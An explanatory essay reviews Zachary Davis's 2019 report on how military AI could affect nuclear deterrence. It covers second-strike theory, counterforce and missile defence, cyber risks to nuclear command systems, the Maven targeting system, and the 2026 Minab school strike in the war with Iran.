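# Zachary Davis's "Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield" and its use of Cold War deterrence theory

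## The 2019 paper and the deterrence theory behind it

*Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* is a short report by Zachary Davis on how military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear deterrence. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The report was published in March 2019 by the Center for Global Security Research, a policy institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Davis wrote for American defence policy officials and analysts, and he judged AI by ideas that strategists developed during the Cold War. He listed many ways in which AI could upset the nuclear balance, but concluded that "the fundamental calculus of deterrence remains sturdy".

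Davis came to the subject from nuclear weapons rather than computing. He holds a doctorate in international relations, began his career at the Congressional Research Service, and later served the State Department, congressional committees and the National Security Council. He specializes in counterproliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear and similar weapons), which he teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School. He also specializes in South Asia and edited a book on the military standoff between India and Pakistan. Yet neither country figures in the argument of the 2019 report, whose cases nearly all set the United States and its allies against Russia or China.

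He had also co-edited two books on "strategic latency", roughly the military potential of a technology that no one has yet made into a weapon. "Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield" (2019) treats AI as another technology with this potential. A later volume, *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021), applied the idea to special operations forces.

### The workshop and the two versions

The report draws on a workshop that the Center held on 20 and 21 September 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a non-governmental organisation now called the Institute for Security and Technology. Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and company representatives discussed whether Washington should change its approach to nuclear deterrence because of AI. Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, asked whether deterrence would need rethinking "by the end of the next decade".

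Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) report in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* that the participants disagreed. Some thought an AI arms race had already begun, while others thought the consequences were exaggerated and the technology was not ready for "prime time". The sceptics pointed to unreliable data, neural networks that regularly misread their inputs, algorithms that worked only in a narrow range of conditions, and the difficulty of finding out why a system had reached its answer. AI was already proving useful for recognising objects, running simulations and analysing information, and the doubts were mostly about lethal weapons.

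The participants were unsure about the theory too. The Cold War idea of stability grew out of a contest between two superpowers, but they saw a world with several major powers, a rising risk of limited war, and rivalry in cyberspace and outer space. They left open which Cold War lessons still applied. Because most AI has civilian as well as military uses, they thought it nearly impossible to verify a treaty limiting it, and other Cold War tools, such as hotlines between leaders, might not adapt easily either. Yet the summary also contains a judgement very close to the one Davis published six months later, that no near-term application changed the basic logic of deterrence. Gasser and colleagues concede that direct evidence was "in short supply", so Davis took informed opinion from the workshop, some of it contradictory.

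He built the report around five questions:

- Which military applications of AI are likely in the near term?
- Which of them matter for the stability of strategic deterrence, and how could AI alter its calculus?
- How could AI affect stability within a region?
- How does regional stability bear on strategic deterrence?
- What are the risks of unintended consequences and of strategic surprise, meaning a highly consequential threat or event of which decision-makers had no adequate warning?

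Davis promises only "first-order arguments" and wants to "set an agenda" without going deeply into any part of it. That description is fair, since the report contains no model and tests no system, and its notes rely heavily on press articles and policy studies.

Davis revised the text for *PRISM*, a quarterly of the US National Defense University that reaches more than 10,000 officials, soldiers and practitioners. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (October 2019) keeps most of the wording but changes the order and some of the claims. The printed article is in Vol. 8, No. 2; the journal's web page mistakenly gives No. 3. Davis credits a publication related to the March report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Military* (February 2019), which opens in almost the same words. Its subtitle, "Forever Altering Strategic Stability", is much bolder than Davis's conclusion.

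### Second strikes and stability

The deterrence theory that Davis borrows owes much to Albert Wohlstetter's research at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s on how the US Air Force would use its nuclear bombers in a war. He found that the bombers would first fly to overseas bases within reach of Soviet aircraft and stand there close together, next to the fuel tanks. By his calculation, 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers at those bases. Wohlstetter argued that only the weapons that survive an attack count toward deterrence, so a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Many people had assumed that matching or outnumbering the Soviet arsenal was enough to deter, as Michael Gerson recounts in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013).

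An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose North and South each have 50 cities and 100 missiles, each missile can destroy one city, and both sides keep their missiles at a handful of known bases. If North fires a few missiles at South's bases without warning, only one southern missile survives. North then loses one city, but its remaining missiles can destroy all 50 of South's. South could do the same to North by striking first.

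In a crisis, South's leaders have to estimate the probability *p* that North is about to attack. If they wait, they lose 50*p* cities on average. If they strike first, they lose one. Striking first therefore loses fewer cities on average when 50*p* is greater than 1, which means when they put *p* above 2 percent. North's leaders can do the same calculation, and South's leaders know it, which raises *p* further, so a war can start even if neither side wants one.

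The attack in the example is a counterforce strike, which targets an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. Suppose next that each side moves 60 of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find. Whoever strikes first now faces 60 missiles in return, enough to destroy all 50 cities. The expected loss is 50*p* cities from waiting and 50 from striking first, so neither side has a reason to go first, even if it is certain that the other will attack. Both sides now have a second-strike capability, which makes a first strike by either suicidal. Strategists call this situation mutually assured destruction (MAD). It lasts only as long as the submarines stay hidden and the missiles get through. If North learned to find most of the submarines and shoot down most of the remaining missiles, it would again lose fewer cities by striking first, which is why Davis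 worries about AI that improves surveillance and missile defence together.

The example with missiles at known bases is a case of crisis instability, in which each side feels pressure to strike first because it fears that the other will. Arms-race instability is a peacetime problem, in which each side feels pressure to build more or better weapons because it fears falling behind. A security dilemma often drives the build-up. South sees North buying better sensors, cannot tell whether North wants them for defence or for a first strike, and buys more missiles to be safe. North then cannot tell what the missiles are for. The same step can increase one kind of instability and reduce the other. For example, moving missiles onto submarines is an expensive build-up, but it makes a crisis much safer.

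Gasser and colleagues connect AI to both problems. States already fear what rivals may gain from AI and feel they must compete, which resembles the arms-race problem. In the longer run, one state might gain a real advantage and use it in a crisis to force an enemy to choose between escalating and losing.

Strangely, the theory implies that a state should want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory, recalls an example in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces like America's. Some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy he could disarm. McNamara replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to attack.

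Strategic stability, in the narrow sense that follows from deterrence theory, is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage in peacetime. James Acton, in another chapter of the same book, notes that some people use the term to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others use it to mean peaceful relations in general. Davis never defines it. He seems to use the narrow sense when discussing disarming strikes, and a much looser one when he writes that better intelligence on illicit technology transfers would benefit strategic stability. The looser sense makes it easier to count a use of AI as stabilising.

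Some scholars also object to the theory itself. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, again in Colby and Gerson, argue that Cold War ideas of stability have little relevance in a world of many powers, and doubt that MAD would prevent a naval clash between China and the United States over Taiwan. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that the United States never simply accepted mutual vulnerability. It also practised extended deterrence, a promise to protect allies, with nuclear weapons if need be. A threat to start a nuclear war over West Berlin was hard to believe from a country that would not survive one, so American strategists, Schelling among them, looked for ways to make nuclear threats useful while trying to make nuclear war unlikely. Davis has the same two aims. He wants AI to bring "maximum advantage for the U.S. and allies" and do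 little harm to strategic stability, but he does not say which aim should take priority when they conflict.

Even so, analysts of military AI still begin their analysis with second-strike capability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines stability as the absence of pressure to attack first. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems.

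### How Davis sorts military AI

Davis distinguishes narrow from general AI and limits the rest of his report to narrow AI. Narrow AI consists of tools for specific tasks, mostly software that learns to recognise patterns in large data sets. His examples include market research, quality control and logistics. General AI would reproduce human reasoning across tasks. He thought IBM's Watson and Google's DeepMind had made breakthroughs towards general AI but were still far from achieving it, and he regarded robot armies as science fiction.

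Narrow AI was easier to distinguish from general AI in 2019. Horowitz still confines himself to algorithms for a specific task, but the literature he reviews is increasingly about large language models. One such model can translate, summarise and write code, so it is not a narrow tool in Davis's sense, but it does not necessarily match human reasoning in every area either.

Davis also separates two levels of war. At the operational level, AI affects how forces fight and whether they reach their military objectives. At the strategic level, it affects political decisions about the scale of a war, escalation, and therefore deterrence.

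His operational examples in the March report are:

- navigation software for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, including swarms;
- simulations and wargames, among them the models that let scientists check nuclear warheads without test explosions;
- intelligence analysis, such as a Livermore project in which neural networks search images, text and video for signs of nuclear proliferation.

His strategic examples are:

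- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), that is, finding and following military targets, on a global scale;
- precise targeting of aircraft carriers, mobile missiles or nuclear weapons;
- missile defence;
- cyber operations, which might reach a country's command networks.

In March Davis placed two things at the strategic level: Project Maven, the programme that the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and a passage on defeating Russian and Chinese anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the missiles and other defences that keep an opponent's forces out of a region. By October he had moved both to the operational level, almost unchanged. He had also defined "strategic" actions as "extraordinarily consequential" ones that can shift the balance of power. Maven's first job, helping to locate Islamic State fighters, does not meet that test, but similar software that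 searched for mobile nuclear missiles might well. Both versions also allow that many tactical gains from AI could add up to a strategic one. The level therefore depends on the target and on the combined effect of the gains, so the Pentagon's classification of a system as "operational" is little guide to whether a nuclear-armed rival will see it that way.

### The four conclusions

Davis reaches four conclusions about deterrence and stability.

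- AI could make states more afraid of a surprise attack, because better surveillance, precise weapons and missile defences might together make a disarming first strike look possible.
- Its effect on regional stability in Asia and Europe will be mixed, though he expects AI to help the United States and its allies against A2/AD at first.
- Competition in military AI could, in certain conditions, benefit stability, since rivals will catch up and a balance of power may hold.
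- Uncertainty about AI may bring consequences that nobody intended. Among his examples are corrupted data, machine error, fighting too fast for diplomacy, and cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces.

The sentence about the "sturdy" calculus of deterrence appears under the third of these, next to the claim that AI is not giving anyone a definitive advantage. In October Davis changed "sturdy" to "steady", a minor change. Other edits made the text a little more cautious. In March he wrote that decisions of war and peace "cannot, and will not" be left to predictive software, and in October he kept only "cannot". He also added an exception to his claim that AI-assisted wargames are unlikely to undermine stability, for cases where the results mislead decision-makers.

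Davis ended the March report by stating that advances in AI would not undermine recent changes in the US deterrence posture, "at least in the near term", with a note to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's statement of nuclear policy. He left that sentence out of PRISM, the largest cut between the two versions, and gave no reason. He may have changed his mind, or an editor may have wanted a shorter ending. The broader judgement about deterrence is in both versions.

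## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

Davis's argument that AI could make a disarming first strike possible, or at least make it look possible, has four steps:

1. AI sorts data from satellites, drones and other sensors quickly enough to find and follow mobile missiles, and perhaps one day submarines.
2. Precise weapons destroy whatever the software has found.
3. Missile defences, which use AI to track warheads and tell them apart from decoys, shoot down most of what the victim still manages to launch.
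4. The victim loses its ability to retaliate, or its leaders come to fear that it will.

Davis expects a state that fears a disarming strike to react whether or not its rival could really carry one out. He writes that AI "may be seen by others as eroding mutual strategic vulnerability". The threatened state might decide to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. A false alarm from a faulty sensor could then start a nuclear war.

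### Davis's reply to himself

Davis doubts that leaders would launch a first strike even if AI slightly improved the odds of destroying all but a few of an enemy's weapons. He argues that the attacker would still risk catastrophe and would have no plan for the aftermath. The decision rests with political leaders, whose first duty is still to avoid war. The threatened state would also harden and camouflage its forces and build better defences. He therefore expects an arms competition more than a surprise attack.

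This is a good reply if the attacker is at peace and expects to stay there, but it is weaker in a crisis. In the earlier example of North and South, South's leaders did better to strike first, even though they would lose a city, once they put the chance of a northern attack above 2 percent. A few surviving weapons may not deter leaders who think a much larger attack is already on its way.

Pearl Harbor, one of Davis's two precedents, also gives reason to doubt that bad odds always restrain governments. American officials knew in 1941 that Japan could send a fleet across the Pacific, but they misjudged how much risk its leaders would accept. Davis concludes that intentions matter as well as capabilities. Japan attacked a country with a much larger economy, had no means of disarming it, and lost the war. The comparison is loose, because Japan's leaders did not face nuclear retaliation.

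Davis's other precedent is a March 2018 speech in which Vladimir Putin called Russia's new weapons "invincible" against any missile defence. Davis reads the speech as an effort to preserve mutual assured destruction. It supports his point about perception, since American defences were far too small to stop Russia's arsenal and Putin was responding mostly to what they might become. But it is poor evidence about AI, because Davis's source for calling the weapons "AI-guided" is an opinion article in Defense One with a headline about using AI and robotics to beat them.

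The military side of the argument owes more to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose 2017 article on counterforce Davis cites. They summarise it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. By 2017 better navigation and guidance had raised that chance to about 90 percent. Better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions had left fewer targets to hit. AI is only one of the further improvements they list, so on their account it adds to a trend that began without it. Unlike Davis, Lieber and Press also distinguish between the most powerful countries, which they expect to keep forces that can survive an attack, and weaker states with small arsenals, which worry them more.

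### How good would the strike have to be?

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each. An attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcome for each is independent of the others. In the last column, missile defences also stop half of the warheads launched.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing arrives, with defences |
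|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 61% |

The 37 percent is 0.99 to the power of 100. With the defences, each launcher has a 1 percent chance of surviving and a 0.5 percent chance of both surviving and landing its warhead, so the last figure is 0.995 to the power of 100. The two success rates are plausible for silos. On Lieber and Press's figures, one warhead destroys a silo 90 percent of the time, so two would destroy it 99 percent of the time if their failures were unrelated.

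Even in the better case, the attacker has a 39 percent chance of being hit at least once. To reduce that chance to 1 percent with the same defences, it would need a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The example also understates the risk to the attacker by assuming one warhead per launcher, since one missile submarine can carry far more.

But the assumption that launchers survive independently of one another is doubtful, because the same software would search for all of them, and a decoy that fools it once may fool it repeatedly. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the system finds every launcher and a 1 percent chance that the victim has a decoy that defeats it completely. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives is now 99 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. A reckless leader might prefer those odds, though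 the rare failure would be far worse.

The attacker also could not know beforehand which odds it faced, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast while discussing their *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

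### Finding the weapons

Mobile launchers are the targets AI is best suited to finding. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software could learn to recognise launchers from images of public parades. Winter-Levy accepts that this could reduce the area to search, and so the number of warheads needed to bombard it, by orders of magnitude. But the defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to respond. It can cheaply hang netting over roads, build decoys, move launchers at night or under cloud, and drive them faster. In a war, it could also attack the satellites.

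Submarines are harder to find because radar hardly penetrates seawater. Navies rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy counters that the ocean is vast, shipping is making it noisier, and patrolling it would take an enormous number of underwater drones. A defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

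Hiding at sea has failed before, though. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He does not think it was ever good enough for a disarming strike. The Soviet record is also a poor guide to America's submarines, which have direct access to two oceans. In *Correspondence*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable.

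No government has publicly shown that it can follow all of a major rival's missile submarines. That doesn't prove none can, since a navy with this ability would have every reason to keep it secret. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

Bombers on the ground are much easier to find. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked long-range bombers at their airfields, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and switched from human control to AI guidance along a planned route. The AI was reportedly used for navigation, and the aircraft stood in the open at well-known bases, so the attack is little evidence that AI can find hidden weapons. But it shows that a state without nuclear weapons can hit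 part of a nuclear force with cheap drones.

### Stopping the survivors

A large US programme now supports Davis's third step. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from powers of any size. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, set narrower priorities in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The shield is now meant mainly to defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The first stage, due by 2028, is meant to connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, to add new technology.

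Golden Dome's software is further along than its weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the command software and the links from sensors to weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, but flight tests don't begin until 2027. The programme's funding is also uncertain. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that a Republican-led committee in Congress cut the request in November. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme's deputy director maintains work is continuing with funds already committed.

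The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a shield broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts his programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of its design. The CBO's version has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, but TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports they could engage only ten targets at once. Interceptors circle the Earth, so most are in the wrong place when a missile is launched.

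Ten is very few against Russia or China, which have hundreds of missiles, but it is also the average number of survivors in the first row of the table. A shield that is useless against a full attack could therefore look threatening to a rival that imagines it stopping the few missiles left after a first strike. The rival could get round the shield by firing its remaining missiles together from one place, so that few interceptors are in range. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath any missile shield, and Winter-Levy notes that a state could smuggle in nuclear devices much as Ukraine smuggled in its drones.

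### Would a large lead in AI change the answer?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction, because an attacker would have to solve all these problems at once while its rivals kept responding. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the policy institute Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that the obstacles are mostly matters of cost and that AI could remove them by the mid-2030s.

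His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI does most of the design, engineering and paperwork, and the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, the defender has the advantage. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites to watch the oceans, swarms of underwater drones, and a vast missile shield. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space and estimates that the leading country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

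According to the CBO's figures, the space layer accounts for about 70 percent of just over $1 trillion in acquisition costs, or roughly $90 million for each of the 7,800 interceptors. At that price, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $9 trillion. If the price fell to a tenth of that, they would cost about $900 billion, which a superpower could spread over 20 years.

Judging by the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale examined, AI could not cut costs tenfold just by taking over research, development and administration. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale thinks it could, because the cost of parts also includes a lot of office work.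 A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Such savings are plausible for some parts, but they depend on factories and test ranges as much as on AI, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace.

Neither side thinks that any country could carry out a disarming first strike now, and both accept that AI would help an attacker. They disagree about whether the attacker or the defender would adapt faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to keep up, since netting and decoys are cheap and a missile shield takes years to build in full view, though they concede that very rapid AI progress could open dangerous "windows" before rivals respond. Pimpale expects the leading country's AI to design answers to each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce new ones.

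They also assume different victims. Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack is a surprise in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most missile submarines in port. The attacker would then have only a few submarines to find at sea, and missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. This is the best part of his case because it greatly narrows the search. But Russia and China could respond by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road, which would cost money and raise the risk of accidents but require no breakthrough.

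An anonymous forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, takes a middle position. It argues that nuclear weapons give a state that is behind in AI more time, but that the time is useful only if the state can develop AI of its own. China could probably use it to make its forces safer, while Russia could not because it has almost no AI industry. If that is right, the size of the AI lead and how long it lasts matter more than any particular sensor.

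Rivals would struggle to measure such a lead. They can count satellites and interceptors, but Winter-Levy points out that they may not notice when software gets much better at reading data that a state already collects. They could not easily rule it out either. This strengthens the worry about perception that Davis raised in 2019. A nervous government might drive its launchers faster or let junior commanders fire them, and either step could cause an accident even if no rival had found a single submarine.

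### "Use it or lose it"

An attacker might also target the networks that control the missiles instead of the missiles themselves. Davis warns that an AI-assisted cyberattack on these NC3 networks could present the victim with a "use it or lose it" situation. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces might launch while they still can, even if the missiles are safe.

When he discusses strikes on command systems, Davis cites James Acton's work on entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is about escalation through misunderstanding rather than a planned first strike. The same satellites and radars often serve both conventional and nuclear war. If China attacked an American early-warning satellite to win a conventional battle, Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. A victim could likewise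 mistake a hacker who is only spying for one preparing to cut its communications. Acton later added a preface to make clear that he does not think the United States could remove China's or Russia's ability to retaliate "today and for the foreseeable future", but escalation could happen even without that capability.

How far AI increases this risk is unclear. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks the flaws it finds could delay or confuse the warning. Command systems have considerable defences. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case London is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built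 Perimeter, a system meant to order retaliation if the leadership died. These defences should make leaders less anxious to fire early. But Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, notes that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American network with fewer backups.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, call "use it or lose it" false logic and argue that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. Recent events give them some support. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to the attack on its bombers. India also struck nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), and that war stayed conventional. But Russia still had its silos and submarines, and its leaders could see roughly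 what they had lost. By contrast, a government that discovers malware in its launch network may not know whether its next order will get through.

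## Faster decisions and machine error in a crisis

A nuclear war could also start without anyone planning a disarming strike. Davis argues that AI could turn a crisis into a war by making armed forces act faster than diplomats can negotiate, or by giving commanders wrong information. He considers speed an advantage in battle, because a force that moves and shoots sooner is harder to hit and can surprise its enemy. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, the same speed could leave leaders too little time to find an alternative to war.

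### October 1962

Davis uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent. It began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 19 October 1962, three days into the crisis, the air force general Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except "direct military action right now". Kennedy did not order an attack, and the two governments reached a settlement on 28 October. Davis thinks faster decisions could have pushed the crisis towards "logical, but undesirable, outcomes". He adds that battle-management software does not track negotiations, so it could recommend a strike that makes military sense while diplomats are close to a deal.

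Historians later learned that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons unknown to American officials, which makes LeMay's advice to strike quickly look even worse. But one crisis cannot show how often delay helps, and a government can lose by waiting while its enemy prepares an attack. LeMay also recommended a quick strike without a computer, and Kennedy could have rejected a computer's advice as he rejected LeMay's.

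The same crisis also shows how better information can give leaders more time to decide. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, before the missiles were ready to fire, so Kennedy could spend days discussing what to do. If the photographs had come two weeks later, he would have had less time and worse options. AI that sorts images quickly could give future leaders a similarly early warning.

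AI might give a president more time to decide even after an enemy has launched missiles. Suppose the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 minutes to judge whether the warning is real, which leaves the president 20. If AI cuts the officers' work to two minutes, the president has 28. But that gain disappears if the armed forces use the extra eight minutes to launch sooner, and the other side then has less time too.

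Davis says AI improves intelligence but also rushes decisions, and he never weighs one effect against the other. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general whom Davis quotes, oversaw Project Maven in its early years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) accepts that AI could improve early warning, but on balance he expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

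### What a 90 percent success rate hides

Davis begins his argument about error with data, which may be old, biased or wrong. Image-recognition software confuses similar objects and sometimes reports things that are not there. An enemy can cause such mistakes with decoys or corrupted data, and operators may not notice because neural networks do not show how they reach their answers. AI systems on the same battlefield may also affect one another in untested ways, especially when some belong to the enemy.

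People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but Davis thinks "the loop is getting crowded". Each system has its own chain of command, and the people in it come from different agencies, contractors and allied armies. Coordinating them is hard, especially under pressure to act fast.

He also warns that a 90 percent success rate could mislead decision-makers, but does not explain how. Suppose a system examines 100,000 objects in satellite images, and 100 of them are mobile missile launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other objects. That makes 90 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred points to a launcher. Yet the system is 90 percent accurate, because it classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 objects correctly. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate, even though it would miss every launcher.

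Further checks help if their errors are unrelated. The table shows the results when an object must pass one, two or three checks with the same error rates.

| Checks passed | Launchers still flagged | Other objects still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 73 | 100 | 42% |

After three checks, most alarms are still false and the search has missed 27 launchers. In practice, the checks would often share a weakness. An analyst who looks at the same outdated picture as the software is likely to make the same mistake.

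A system like this still helps analysts decide where to look, since it leaves them about 10,000 objects to examine instead of 100,000. It becomes dangerous when commanders treat an alarm as a target. Early Maven software was often much worse than Davis's hypothetical system. In unfamiliar terrain, its accuracy in detecting objects was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, according to figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

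### Maven from drone video to the war with Iran

Maven has grown substantially since Davis wrote. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or missile to use. The user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September 2026.

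This growth has made one of Davis's doubts outdated. In 2019 he saw no "master mechanism" for connecting the many separate military AI systems, and he expected this to reduce the benefits of speed. By 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. But a shared system can spread one bad record to many more people.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which, according to CSIS, is ten times as many as they could have struck before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The pace also depended on aircraft, missiles and earlier planning, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from Maven. Still, the campaign supports Davis's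 expectation that AI would make an attacking force much faster.

It has not brought victory. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that after nearly nine months Iran is still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

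The war tests how quickly an AI-assisted force can find and hit targets, but it does not test nuclear deterrence, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. It is also not an example of software rushing leaders into war, since Washington chose to start it. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in the first 38 days. A nuclear-armed country under such an attack might well conclude that the attacker was trying to stop it from retaliating, and fire while it still could.

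### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, found that the attack killed at least 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Davis had warned in 2019 that outdated data could lead AI-assisted forces to hit the wrong targets.

The school had once been part of a military base. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. These details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry. It adds that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it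 was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

People had other chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency". Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that also lists staffing cuts as a cause. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because the officials Bloomberg cites describe overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

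Investigators have traced the strike to outdated intelligence, but how much AI contributed is unclear. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime", as Klare reports. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were also blaming overreliance on AI. These accounts are compatible, since people may have failed to update a record and then relied on software to catch the error. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It is not publicly known whether Maven identified the school as a target or passed on one already in the database, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that investigators sent their findings to Central Command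 in April. The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

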